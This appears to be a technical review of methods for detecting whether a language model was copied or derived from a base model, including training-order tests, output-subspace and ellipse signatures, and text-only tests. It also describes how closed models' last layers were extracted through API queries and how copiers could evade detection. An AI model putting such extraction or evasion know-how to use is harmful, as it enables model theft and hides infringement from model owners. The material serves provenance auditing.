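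Three of the exceptions came from OLMo and had p-values between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, which is still strong evidence. The other four were descendants of Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter models and had p-values of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 0.027, 0.33 and 0.64, so the test effectively missed at least two of them.

The three models with the highest p-values had a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 on the original training data, compared with about 3 for their base models. A rise of 1.5 makes each token about 4.5 times less probable on average. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models escaped detection only by becoming much worse. But that may not matter to a company that needs a model for only one purpose. One of the three, fin-pythia-1.4b, was presumably meant for financial text.

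The test found no strong evidence of a match where none existed. When the researchers compared the Pythia descendants with training orders from the wrong Pythia runs, the lowest of 55 p-values was 0.014, about what chance would produce. They also tested a model with the same design as one of the base models, trained on the same data in a different random order, and got p-values between 0.54 and 0.85.

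Tests based on similar output can fail when two models were trained separately on similar data. Model Provenance Testing, an earlier method by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, measures how often two models produce the same next token. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to two 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models from separate training runs, one of which used a version of the data with duplicates removed. Their outputs matched 80% of the time, while a descendant of the first model matched its parent only 77% of the time.

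The new test revealed a probable labelling mistake. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the version of the training data without duplicates. Its probabilities show no sign of that version's order (p = 0.91) but match the order of the original version (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

Traces of the order of the training data can survive a lot of further training. OLMo-7B trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and the order of that first pass was still detectable, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. Potts raises the possibility that someone could hide a copy with little effort by editing its weights directly, but leaves the question open.

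A bigger practical concern is that most of these results rely on an unusually good reference model. For a Pythia model trained on data with duplicates removed, Kuditipudi and colleagues could use its twin trained on the original data as the reference. The table shows how much this helped for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, using 20 million tokens each time.

| Reference model | p-value |
| --- | --- |
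| None | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.008 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.001 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Few developers train the same large model twice. Using the publicly available Llama-3-8B for comparison instead gives far weaker evidence, although more queries would strengthen it. The billion-parameter model worked well at about a seventh of the base model's size, so a developer who expects to need the test could train a small twin on the same data in a different order, at a fraction of the main model's cost.

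The test is also hard for an outsider to run. It needs the suspect model's probabilities for the training texts themselves, which many services don't return directly. In that case, the auditor has to send the first token of a passage and look up the probability of the second, send the first two and look up the third, and so on. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $179 for eight million passages of eight tokens, at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The price is low, but the 56 million requests would take six and a half days at 100 a second, and an operator would probably notice them.

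If the service returns no logprobs, or the right token isn't on its list, the auditor can sample the next token and see whether it matches the training text. One sample per passage can only estimate the probability as 0 or 1, but the errors largely average out over millions of passages. With three million passages, the p-value for OLMo-7B was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ using one sample per passage and 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ using four.

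### Testing text without querying the model

Sometimes an auditor can't query the suspect model and has only text that the model may have generated, such as the posts of a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two versions of the test for this situation.

The first relies on the tendency of models to repeat phrases from their training data, especially recent data. The auditor counts how many short word sequences, up to eight tokens long, the text shares with each batch of training data. The counts should rise towards the end of training if the text came from the base model or a descendant. The researchers tried this on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters at training step 100,000, and on later copies from the same run, which stood in for fine-tuned descendants. These are the median p-values:

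| Amount of text | Unmodified model | After 10% more training | After 43% more training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.28 million tokens | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 6.4 million tokens | 0.002 | 0.093 | 0.42 |
| 19.2 million tokens | 0.0003 | 0.044 | 0.29 |

The abstract's requirement of several hundred thousand tokens looks optimistic, because 640,000 tokens from the unmodified model gave a median of 0.30. The claim that the test withstands substantial fine-tuning also looks optimistic, since 19.2 million tokens (roughly 14 million English words) were not enough for the most heavily trained copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues accept that this version can't identify the author of a few posts, and suggest using it to estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from a given model.

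The second version needs much less text but more computation. The owner goes back to a saved copy of the model from late in training and repeats the last few per cent of the run several times, reshuffling the data each time. The resulting models differ from the original only in the order of their final training data. If a text is clearly more probable under the original than under these models, it probably came from the original or a model derived from it.

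In tests on tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. But even with 32,000 tokens, the test lost its power once the suspect model had been trained on more stories amounting to 1% of the original training data.

The researchers also tried this version on a larger model, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. Three copies of it with different final orders already existed. They generated text with one copy and compared it with the other two. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014.

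That figure overstates the evidence from any single text. The calculation treats the spread between the two comparison copies as exact, but two copies can be very close together by luck. If the likelihoods are normally distributed, allowing for this uncertainty raises the p-value from 0.0014 to about 0.12. A median that low over ten trials still suggests a real effect, because unrelated text should give a median near 0.5. For solid evidence about one text, an owner would need many more reshuffled copies, and each copy of this model requires retraining on 50 billion tokens.

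### What the owner has to provide

To measure the sequence-likelihood gap, the auditor needs the base model's weights, or at least a way to get its probabilities for the suspect's text. If the weights are public, a journalist or a rival company can run the test without asking the owner. The auditor also needs some unrelated models, preferably from the same family, to estimate the gap expected by chance.

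When the auditor can query the suspect model, the training-order test needs the training texts and a record of their order, but not the base model's weights. The owner must have kept that record from the original run or be able to reconstruct it. Pythia and OLMo are unusual because their training texts and order are public. For most models with published weights, only the developer could run the test.

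The order doesn't have to stay secret, so an owner could publish it and let others check the result. A developer may still be reluctant to reveal its training data, for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose disclosing the relative order of only some texts, such as the Wikipedia articles. The p-value remains valid if the subset is chosen without regard to the results, but using fewer texts makes a real descendant harder to detect.

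## Can the geometry of a model's outputs identify it?

A hidden instruction can change the probability a suspect model gives to any particular word, which interferes with both LLMPrint and the sequence-likelihood gap. But it can't change the model's last layer, which limits the combinations of logits the model can produce. These limits differ from model to model, so an auditor who has the base model's last layer can check whether a suspect's output falls within the same limits, without knowing the full prompt.

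### Why outputs lie in a subspace

The network condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers called the hidden state, h. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d hidden dimensions. The logits are

z = Wh

To get a token's logit, the model multiplies its row of W by h, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Here is an invented model with three tokens and two hidden dimensions, with its logits for three hidden states:

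| Token | Row of W | h = (2, 1) | h = (−1, 3) | h = (0.5, −2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| green | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| blue | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | −1.5 |

The logit of "blue" is always the sum of the logits of "red" and "green". We can picture the three logits as a position in a room, with "red" as the distance along one wall, "green" as the distance along the next wall and "blue" as the height. Every output then lies on the same tilted flat sheet, whatever the prompt.

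Suppose a second model has the row (1, −1) for "blue", which tilts its sheet differently. The hidden state (2, 1) now gives the logits (2, 1, 1), which are not on the first model's sheet because 2 + 1 is not 1. The two sheets meet only along the line where the logit of "green" is 0.

Such a sheet is called a subspace. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 4,096 hidden dimensions, so its outputs occupy a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 128,256-dimensional space. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all 128,256 perpendicular directions, so projecting it onto the subspace (moving it to the nearest point there) keeps only 4,096 / 128,256 of its squared length, or about 3.2%. The model's own logits keep all of their squared length, apart from rounding errors.

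Most models give common tokens high scores and rare ones low scores, so an unrelated model's logits aren't random and probably keep well over 3%. The test should still work, because even a 1% loss would be much larger than the rounding errors.

### Adjusting for logprobs

Services return logprobs, which are the logits minus a constant that changes from prompt to prompt. In the three-token example, this makes the test useless, because shifting the sheet by an unknown constant can make it pass through any point in the room.

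A fourth token solves the problem. If "pink" has the row (1, −1), the hidden state (2, 1) gives these values:

| | red | green | blue | pink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Logprob | −1.494 | −2.494 | −0.494 | −2.494 |

The logprob of "blue" is no longer the sum of the logprobs of "red" and "green". But the logprobs of "blue" and "pink" still add up to twice the logprob of "red". Both sides equal −2.988, because the constant appears twice on each side and cancels.

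Yang and Wu make the adjustment by adding a column of ones to W, so that the subspace includes every constant shift. For Llama-3-8B, this raises the subspace's dimension from 4,096 to 4,097, which makes almost no difference in a space of 128,256 dimensions.

### Recovering the last layer

Researchers had long known about this limit on a model's outputs, called the softmax bottleneck. In March 2024, Finlayson and colleagues showed that it reveals details of closed models, as did *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

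Both teams could find the subspace without knowing W. Once someone has collected d linearly independent outputs, every later output is a linear combination of them, so the hidden size is the largest number of independent outputs that can be collected. Carlini and colleagues recovered the size of five of six open models to within one dimension. They got 757 for the sixth, GPT-2 Small, which effectively uses only 757 of its 768 hidden dimensions. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues found that the number of independent outputs stopped growing between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, a more common size, and that corrupted outputs had inflated the count.

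The same outputs also reveal most of the last layer. If Q is a matrix with one output in each column, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into

Q = UΣVᵀ, where UΣ = WG

G is an unknown d-by-d matrix. This method can't recover W itself, because a model with the last layer WG and the hidden states G⁻¹h would produce the same outputs. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, in the form WG for under $20, before OpenAI and Google tightened their interfaces.

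An auditor doesn't need to know G, because W and WG span the same subspace. Reordering the hidden dimensions also leaves the subspace unchanged, so a copier can't hide that way, even though reordering defeats simple comparisons of weights.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the subspace to identify which model had produced an output. They tested an output from the Pythia-70m checkpoint saved at training step 120,000. The output fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after it.

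### Yang and Wu's ownership test

Yang and Wu turned the subspace into a test of ownership later in 2024, and Yang and Wu (2026), in *Unveiling Hidden Model Fingerprints in API-protected LLMs*, present the same pair of checks. The first finds the hidden state x̂ that comes closest to reproducing the suspect's output s, then measures what is left over:

distance = |s − Wx̂|

A distance near zero means that the output could have come from the base model's last layer.

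The second check is for suspects whose last layer has changed a little. LoRA fine-tuning adds a product of two thin matrices, AB, to a weight matrix. If the copier applies it to the last layer, the logits become

(W + AB)h = Wh + A(Bh)

The extra term is a combination of A's columns, so if A has 16 columns, the outputs can leave the old subspace in at most 16 new directions. The auditor therefore checks the suspect's outputs one by one, expands the subspace to include each output that lies outside it, and counts the expansions.

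Yang and Wu used Google's Gemma, which has 2,048 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, as the base model. They made 12 fine-tuned versions with LoRA, changing only attention weights in six and only the last layer in the other six. They collected 300 outputs from each model. For the results below, they rebuilt the full probabilities from top-5 lists.

| Suspect | Distance | Added dimensions |
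| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma itself | 0.0034 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned attention | 0.00014 to 0.0036 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned last layer | 660,000 to 750,000 | 11 to 22 |
| "Gemma-2" | 550,000 | 300 |

Gemma's one added dimension is the constant shift in the logprobs. The distances are probably squared, since they would otherwise be implausibly large. An unsquared distance of 700,000 would mean a typical error of about 1,400 per logit. If 700,000 is the squared distance, the typical error is about 1.7, which is more believable.

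The first check gives a clear yes or no, but the distance doesn't measure how closely two models are related. The lightly fine-tuned versions of Gemma were further from it than "Gemma-2" was. The second check separates them much better. (The printed procedure omits the step of adding each misfit to the subspace. Without it, the fine-tuned models would presumably have scored 300 too.)

"Gemma-2" is the only non-match in the experiment, and it isn't clear that it was unrelated. Yang and Wu describe it as a new version with the same structure. With 3,000 outputs, they counted 2,052 added dimensions, about as many dimensions as the model has. They conclude that it was either extensively fine-tuned or trained from scratch, and if it was fine-tuned, the test failed to identify a descendant.

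### The elliptical signature

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) uses a stricter limit on the outputs. Just before the last layer, almost every current model normalises its hidden state, rescaling it to a fixed length, so all the possible normalised states lie on a sphere. The model then stretches and shifts this sphere and multiplies it by W, which turns it into an ellipsoid.

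Suppose the three-token model fixes the length of its hidden state at 1. The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) gives the logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4). The squares of the first two logits always add up to 1, so the outputs lie on an ellipse within the sheet. The point (2, 1, 3) is on the sheet but not on the ellipse, since 2² + 1² = 5.

To check an output, an auditor reverses the last layer's operations and sees whether the result has length 1. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on models from the Olmo, Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, so that the subspace could not be used to identify the source. The model that produced an output was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was the previous checkpoint of the same Olmo model.

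The ellipse's main advantage over the subspace is that it is hard to forge. Forging a signature means producing logprobs that pass the check without having the model's parameters. The subspace signature is easy to forge because any combination of d collected outputs passes. To determine the ellipse, a forger needs about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, one for each unknown coefficient in its equation. That is 5 outputs for two dimensions and 8,394,752 for 4,096.

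Finlayson and colleagues estimated what the queries would cost at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama-3-70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The forger must then fit an ellipse to the outputs, which takes time that grows with the sixth power of the hidden size. Finlayson and colleagues timed fits in up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated to 254 years for a hidden size of 4,096 and about 16,000 years for 8,192. They offer these numbers only as a rough guide.

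Faster methods could reduce the fitting time. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) puts the best known time at d to the power 2ω, where d is the hidden size and ω describes how fast the time needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that ω can't be lower than 2, so the fitting time would still grow with at least the fourth power of the hidden size. For a hidden size of 4,096, the equations alone would fill over 500 terabytes. Faster fitting also wouldn't reduce the cost of the queries.

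It is also still unknown whether someone could forge single outputs without fitting the ellipse. None of this protects a model with published weights, because anyone can compute its ellipse.

### A secret ellipse as a key

Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipse of a closed model as a secret key. The developer gives the ellipse to a trusted third party but keeps the rest of the model private. If a customer later sues over a harmful answer and the developer denies that its model produced it, the third party can check whether the answer's logprobs lie on the ellipse without needing the prompt or the full weights.

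A dishonest customer could save genuine outputs from many queries and string them together into an answer the model never gave. The developer could guard against this by recording every output, but that would be expensive. Alternatively, the third party could check whether each step fits the ones before it, because logprobs contain a lot of information about the preceding text.

The scheme protects a developer from forgery by outsiders, but it doesn't protect a company accused of copying, because the owner of the base model has the parameters and could fabricate perfect evidence without querying the suspect model. In a dispute over copying, a neutral party should therefore run the queries.

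### The same model or a descendant?

Both signatures are much better at identifying the exact model that produced an output than at showing that one model was derived from another. Finlayson and colleagues don't count the ellipse as a fingerprint, because a fingerprint should survive changes to the model, and changing the relevant parameters erases the ellipse. The ranking signature in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, which uses the order of the tokens, is even more fragile, because any change to the weights changes it completely.

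For an auditor looking for descendants, it matters most what the copier did to the last layer:

| Change to the base model | Effect on the subspace | Likely test result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions, or training that leaves the last layer alone | None | Match |
| LoRA on the last layer | A few new directions | Fails the distance check, but few added dimensions |
| Further training of all weights | The whole subspace tilts | Fails the distance check; the count can rise to the full hidden size |
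| New last layer | A different subspace | No match |

The third row is the hardest case because a strict count can't distinguish light retraining from an unrelated model. Even a tiny change to every weight can add thousands of new directions. An approximate comparison can do better, since the subspace may have tilted only slightly.

When testing REEF, Zhang and colleagues ran Yang and Wu's method on descendants of Llama-2-7b, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. Three models with up to 1.8 billion tokens of further training all scored 0.9999. Code Llama scored 0.78 after 500 billion tokens, and Llemma scored 0.64 after 700 billion. A Chinese model scored only 0.70 after 13 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to its enlarged vocabulary.

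FuseLLM-7b's developers made it by combining the output distributions of three models. It scored 0.9999 against Llama-2-7b, whose weights it largely shares, but 0.01 or less against the other two. The signature therefore detects copied weights but not distillation, as a test for derived models should.

These results are encouraging for identifying lightly trained copies, but they don't give a false positive rate. Most of the low-scoring comparisons involved models with different vocabularies, which are easy to distinguish. Unrelated models that share the base model's vocabulary are harder to distinguish, and a score of 0.64 is difficult to interpret without comparisons with several of them.

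A match is strong evidence that the suspect uses the base model's last layer. It can't show which descendant the suspect is, because descendants with the same last layer share one subspace. A failure to match is only weak evidence that the suspect has a different origin, because a company could escape the test by slightly fine-tuning the model, as Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

### How many logprobs does the test need?

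Each logprob gives the auditor one equation. For Llama-3-8B, the 4,097 unknowns are the 4,096 entries of the hidden state and the constant shift. With 4,097 logprobs or fewer, some hidden state will almost always fit perfectly, whichever model produced the output. The auditor therefore needs at least 4,098 logprobs from the same position in the text before the test can rule out Llama-3-8B as the source.

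A top-20 list therefore fits practically every model. Collecting more lists doesn't help, because each new prompt has its own hidden state and adds 20 equations but 4,097 unknowns. At most, a short list could rule out a base model by falling outside the range that model's ellipse allows.

Logit bias offers a way around this. The auditor adds a large bias b to a token to push it into the list, then compares it with a reference token that has no bias:

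true logprob = reported logprob − b + (reference's usual logprob − reference's reported logprob)

Suppose "red" normally has a logprob of −0.4. With a bias of 15 on "kiwi", the service reports −0.127 for "kiwi" and −2.527 for "red". The true logprob of "kiwi" is −0.127 − 15 + (−0.4 + 2.527) = −13.0. (Yang and Wu's printed formula for top-k lists leaves out the bias, but the version by Finlayson and colleagues includes it.)

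With a top-20 list, each query reveals 19 new tokens, so an auditor could collect 4,098 logprobs in a little over 200 queries. The service's answers may vary between queries, in which case the logprobs won't all come from the same output. Finlayson and colleagues therefore leave the two most probable tokens without a bias and use the gap between their logprobs to tell which version of the output each query returned.

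Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full output without logit bias. Few services from the leading developers now offer both logprobs and logit bias, and a company hiding a copied model can switch off either. So although the subspace test is powerful in theory, it is rarely possible against an uncooperative service.

*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) presents BReF, a later method that needs only four logprobs per query. BReF asks multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. It makes small changes to each question, such as adding a space, and records how the logprobs of the four labels change. Two models count as similar if their logprobs move in the same directions on the 25 questions that affect both of them most.

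BReF ranked the right parent first among 19 candidates for all 22 models with documented parents. Its AUC was 1.00 when the other candidates came from different families, but 0.90 when they came from the same family. When the order of the answers changed, BReF ranked the right parent first for between 18 and 20 of the models.

BReF needs 13,594 queries per model, and all four labels must appear in the service's list. Unlike the subspace test, it also depends on the exact prompt, so a hidden instruction could change its result. The candidates in these tests always included the right parent, but an auditor's candidates may not, and the ranking would still put some model first.

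## What can be tested when a service returns only text?

Without logprobs, LLMPrint needs 100 times as many queries, and the text-only training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues can need millions of tokens. Several other methods were designed to work from text alone and need much less text.

### Matching next words

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares how models continue half-finished sentences such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". The auditor sends the same fragments to the suspect model, the base model and several controls, which are unrelated models of a similar kind, and looks only at the first token of each continuation. The similarity of two models is the share of fragments they continue with the same token. A fragment like "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues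 it the same way.

Unrelated models often agree too, so the auditor checks whether the suspect agrees with the base model more than with any of the controls. Each control gets its own test. If the suspect agrees with the base model on a share μ of T fragments and with control i on a share μᵢ, and m is the average of the two shares, the standard test for comparing proportions uses

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

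A large z gives a small p-value. In this invented example, the suspect agrees with the base model on 52% of 1,000 fragments:

| Control | Agreement with the suspect | p-value | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 41% | below 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 43% | 0.00003 | 0.025 |
| C | 46% | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The limits come from the Holm–Bonferroni correction for running several tests at once. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. The suspect counts as derived only if all the p-values are within their limits, as they all are here. With the same percentages but only 200 fragments, the p-value for control C would be 0.12, and the test would find no match.

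When the auditor has one base model in mind, the correction is stricter than necessary, because the suspect has to beat every control and adding controls therefore makes a false match less likely. A bigger problem is that a difference can be significant without descent. An independent model will agree with one candidate slightly more than with the others, perhaps because of similar training data, and with enough fragments even a tiny lead becomes significant.

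The table below shows this effect. Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the true positive rate. The larger models are 100 descendants of ten base models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters. The smaller models are 383 descendants and 148 independent models, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

| Fragments | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
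| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Nikolić and colleagues report 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall with 3,000 fragments. More fragments would hardly raise recall, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases for the larger models and 89% for the smaller ones.

The false positive rate can exceed 10% even when precision is above 90%. All the larger models had a parent among the ten candidates, so the only possible error was naming the wrong parent. For the smaller models, the figures at 2,000 fragments imply about 26 wrong matches. If all of these involved independent models, the false positive rate would be 17%.

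In these tests the auditor did not start with a suspected parent. When Nikolić and colleagues named one, as an accuser would, precision rose to nearly 100%. But they picked the wrong parents at random, whereas a real auditor suspects a model because it resembles the base model. The test could wrongly link two models trained separately on similar data, like the Pythia pair that Kuditipudi and colleagues compared.

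The choice of controls also matters. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for medicine and coding. Two coding models agree on many tokens that a general model wouldn't choose, so an auditor investigating a coding model needs other coding models as controls. A control that itself descends from the base model can hide a real match.

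An auditor can use fewer queries by choosing fragments on which known models disagree. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 candidates for every fragment they kept. This reduced the agreement between two sizes of GPT-2 from 64% to 16%, and 500 chosen fragments then worked about as well as 3,000 random ones. However, the p-values are no longer formally guaranteed, because the fragments are no longer independent.

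In the *Stemma* comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that this method's AUC was 0.988 with bare text but only 0.556 when each model received prompts in its usual format. A chat model that receives half a sentence as a message may comment on it instead of finishing it.

### Scoring the suspect's text with other models

Computing the sequence-likelihood gap requires the suspect's own logprobs. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from unrelated public models instead. Its method, TOPF (token-level probability fingerprinting), checks whether the suspect's text is predictable under the base model in a way that it isn't under these reference models.

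Suppose the suspect ends a maths answer with "So x equals 7". The auditor runs this text through the base model and two reference models and records the logprob that each gives every token. These values are invented:

| Model | So | x | equals | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Reference A | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| Reference B | −0.9 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −0.2 |

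Once the calculation is done, every model expects "7", so that column is uninformative. Writing "equals" instead of "=" is a habit that only the base model finds fairly likely. Yang and colleagues call such a table a probability matrix. They use it as follows:

1. The base model and three reference models answer 500 prompts three times each, which gives 6,000 answers. The prompts cover maths, logic, programming, general questions and news summaries.
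2. All four models score every answer. Each answer then has a matrix with four rows and 1,024 columns, one for each token, after cutting or padding the text to that length.
3. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each matrix into a vector. Its training pulls together the vectors of answers from the same model and pushes apart those from different models. This takes about three minutes on one GPU.
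4. The auditor averages each model's vectors to get a centre for that model.
5. The suspect answers 20 of the prompts once each. The auditor scores and encodes the answers in the same way and averages the vectors.

The encoder's first layers detect patterns across a few neighbouring tokens, and a small transformer then relates distant parts of the answer.

The final score combines two things. If sₘ is the cosine similarity between the suspect's vector and the centre of model m, then

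score = s_base × exp(κ s_base) / (sum of exp(κ sₘ) over all four models)

where κ controls how sharply the fraction favours the closest centre. Take κ = 10 and a suspect with a similarity of 0.9 to the base model and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to the reference models. The fraction is 0.93 and the score is 0.84. If the similarity to the base model is only 0.6 and the first reference model is closer, at 0.7, the fraction drops to 0.24 and the score to 0.14.

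An unrelated model could still be closer to the base model than to the three reference models if those happen to be very unlike it. Multiplying by s_base reduces this risk somewhat, because an unrelated model's similarity to the base model should be fairly low.

Yang and colleagues tested TOPF on six base models. The first three in the table are reasoning models, and the others are ordinary chat models. The last three columns show the AUCs of white-box methods.

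| Base model | TOPF | Best other text-only method | HuRef | Attention statistics | REEF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.946 | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.841 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.922 | 0.960 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.987 | 0.899 | 0.958 | 0.915 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.822 | 0.875 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.954 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.742 |
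| Mistral-7B | 0.985 | 0.875 | 0.903 | 0.895 | 0.915 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, TOPF separated derived and unrelated models perfectly. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did worse than TRAP, catching 54% of the descendants at a false positive rate of 3%, compared with TRAP's 74%. TRAP is an older method that uses the same kind of search as LLMPrint to find a suffix that makes the base model give a predetermined answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary chat models generate text more consistently than reasoning models, which helps TRAP. That doesn't explain why TOPF did so well on the other two chat models.

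The paper describes TOPF as comparable to white-box methods, and in this table it is, but the white-box methods did unusually badly here. On a larger independent benchmark, HuRef and the attention statistics had AUCs above 0.99.

TOPF's advantage over simpler scoring is also uneven. For the three reasoning models, the best other text-only method measures only how predictable the suspect's text is under the base model. It had a higher AUC than TOPF on the DeepSeek model, but at a false positive rate of 3% it identified 72% of derived models, compared with 93% for TOPF.

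For the DeepSeek model, TOPF had an AUC of 1.000 on every kind of change except merging, where its AUC was 0.114. The test included only one merged model, which TOPF ranked below most unrelated models, so the result is weak evidence about merged models in general.

TOPF also did about as well as Yang and Wu's subspace test on the two base models where Yang and colleagues compared them, even though the subspace test had the suspect's full probabilities. With only the top 20 logits, the subspace test was close to guessing. In this comparison, 20 text answers were therefore better evidence than a short list of logits.

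### Questions that the base model gets wrong

Stemma uses multiple-choice questions that the base model confidently answers wrongly. Good models share most of their correct answers, so those answers are poor evidence of descent. Fewer models make any particular mistake, and a copy is likely to inherit it.

Suppose a question has the options copper, zinc, tin and lead. The right answer is tin, but the base model picks zinc. It might just like the letter B, so Stemma rotates the options until zinc has appeared under every letter. Zhang and colleagues apply this procedure to 3,000 questions from MMLU and keep a question only if it passes three checks:

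- The base model picks the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations.
- On average, that option is at least as probable as the strongest alternative.
- An unrelated model picks it less than half the time.

They rank the remaining questions by how strongly the base model favours its wrong answer and how rarely the unrelated model gives the same one, then use the top 40. This ranking requires the base model's logits, but the suspect model only has to answer each question in all four rotations. Its score is the share of those 160 answers that match the base model's mistakes.

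Unlike LLMPrint, Stemma can use strong preferences, which should survive retraining better, because it has already removed the ones that other models commonly share.

Selected questions distinguish related models from unrelated ones much better than random questions do. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the base model on 32 of 40 random questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

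Zhang and colleagues report that Stemma achieved an AUC of 0.967 across the 770 pairs in their main test, with a true positive rate of 87.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. When the base model had only been pretrained, Stemma's AUC was 0.964, while none of the four rival methods exceeded 0.535. In a second test, the researchers changed how the suspect models were set up, for example by adding hidden instructions, role-play or retrieved documents, and Stemma's AUC was 0.995.

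Before the test, Stemma tries six prompt formats on 100 other questions to find one that gets clear answers from the suspect. This setup could add as many as 600 queries to the 160 used in the test, although the auditor only has to do it once for each suspect.

Stemma is also vulnerable because MMLU is public. An operator could train a copy to answer the MMLU questions differently, and even a company that only wanted better test scores might remove some of the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing several sets of questions or writing private ones. They did not test Stemma against an operator trying to evade it.

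### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) prompts models for a random number, colour, animal or city, or for a coin flip. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked 30 times for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always returned 42. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53.

The full set has ten tasks in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 questions. Bruckner put most of them 30 times each to 165 models on OpenRouter, at an average cost of $0.21 per model. To compare two models on a question, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

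JSD = H(average of the two distributions) − average of H for each distribution

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for a fair coin. If one model always answers "heads" and another answers "heads" and "tails" equally often, the averaged distribution is 75% heads, with an entropy of 0.81. The two models' own entropies, 0 and 1, average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

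Bruckner tested whether a service is running the model it advertises. The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.140, compared with 0.463 between answers from different models. With a single threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. Using eight questions and about 120 queries raised both rates to 10.6%.

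Those genuine comparisons used answers from the same collection. When the reference answers came from a different provider running the same model, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. A customer checking a reseller against the original developer has to make this harder comparison.

An identity check should fail if the provider has swapped in a quantized or retrained copy of a model, but a descent test should still recognise that copy. Bruckner's results show that a model's resemblance to its base can survive retraining or disappear. Cogito v2.1, whose developers trained it from a DeepSeek model, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% expected by chance. The nearest neighbour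 is therefore useful for deciding which base models to test first, but far too unreliable to support an accusation.

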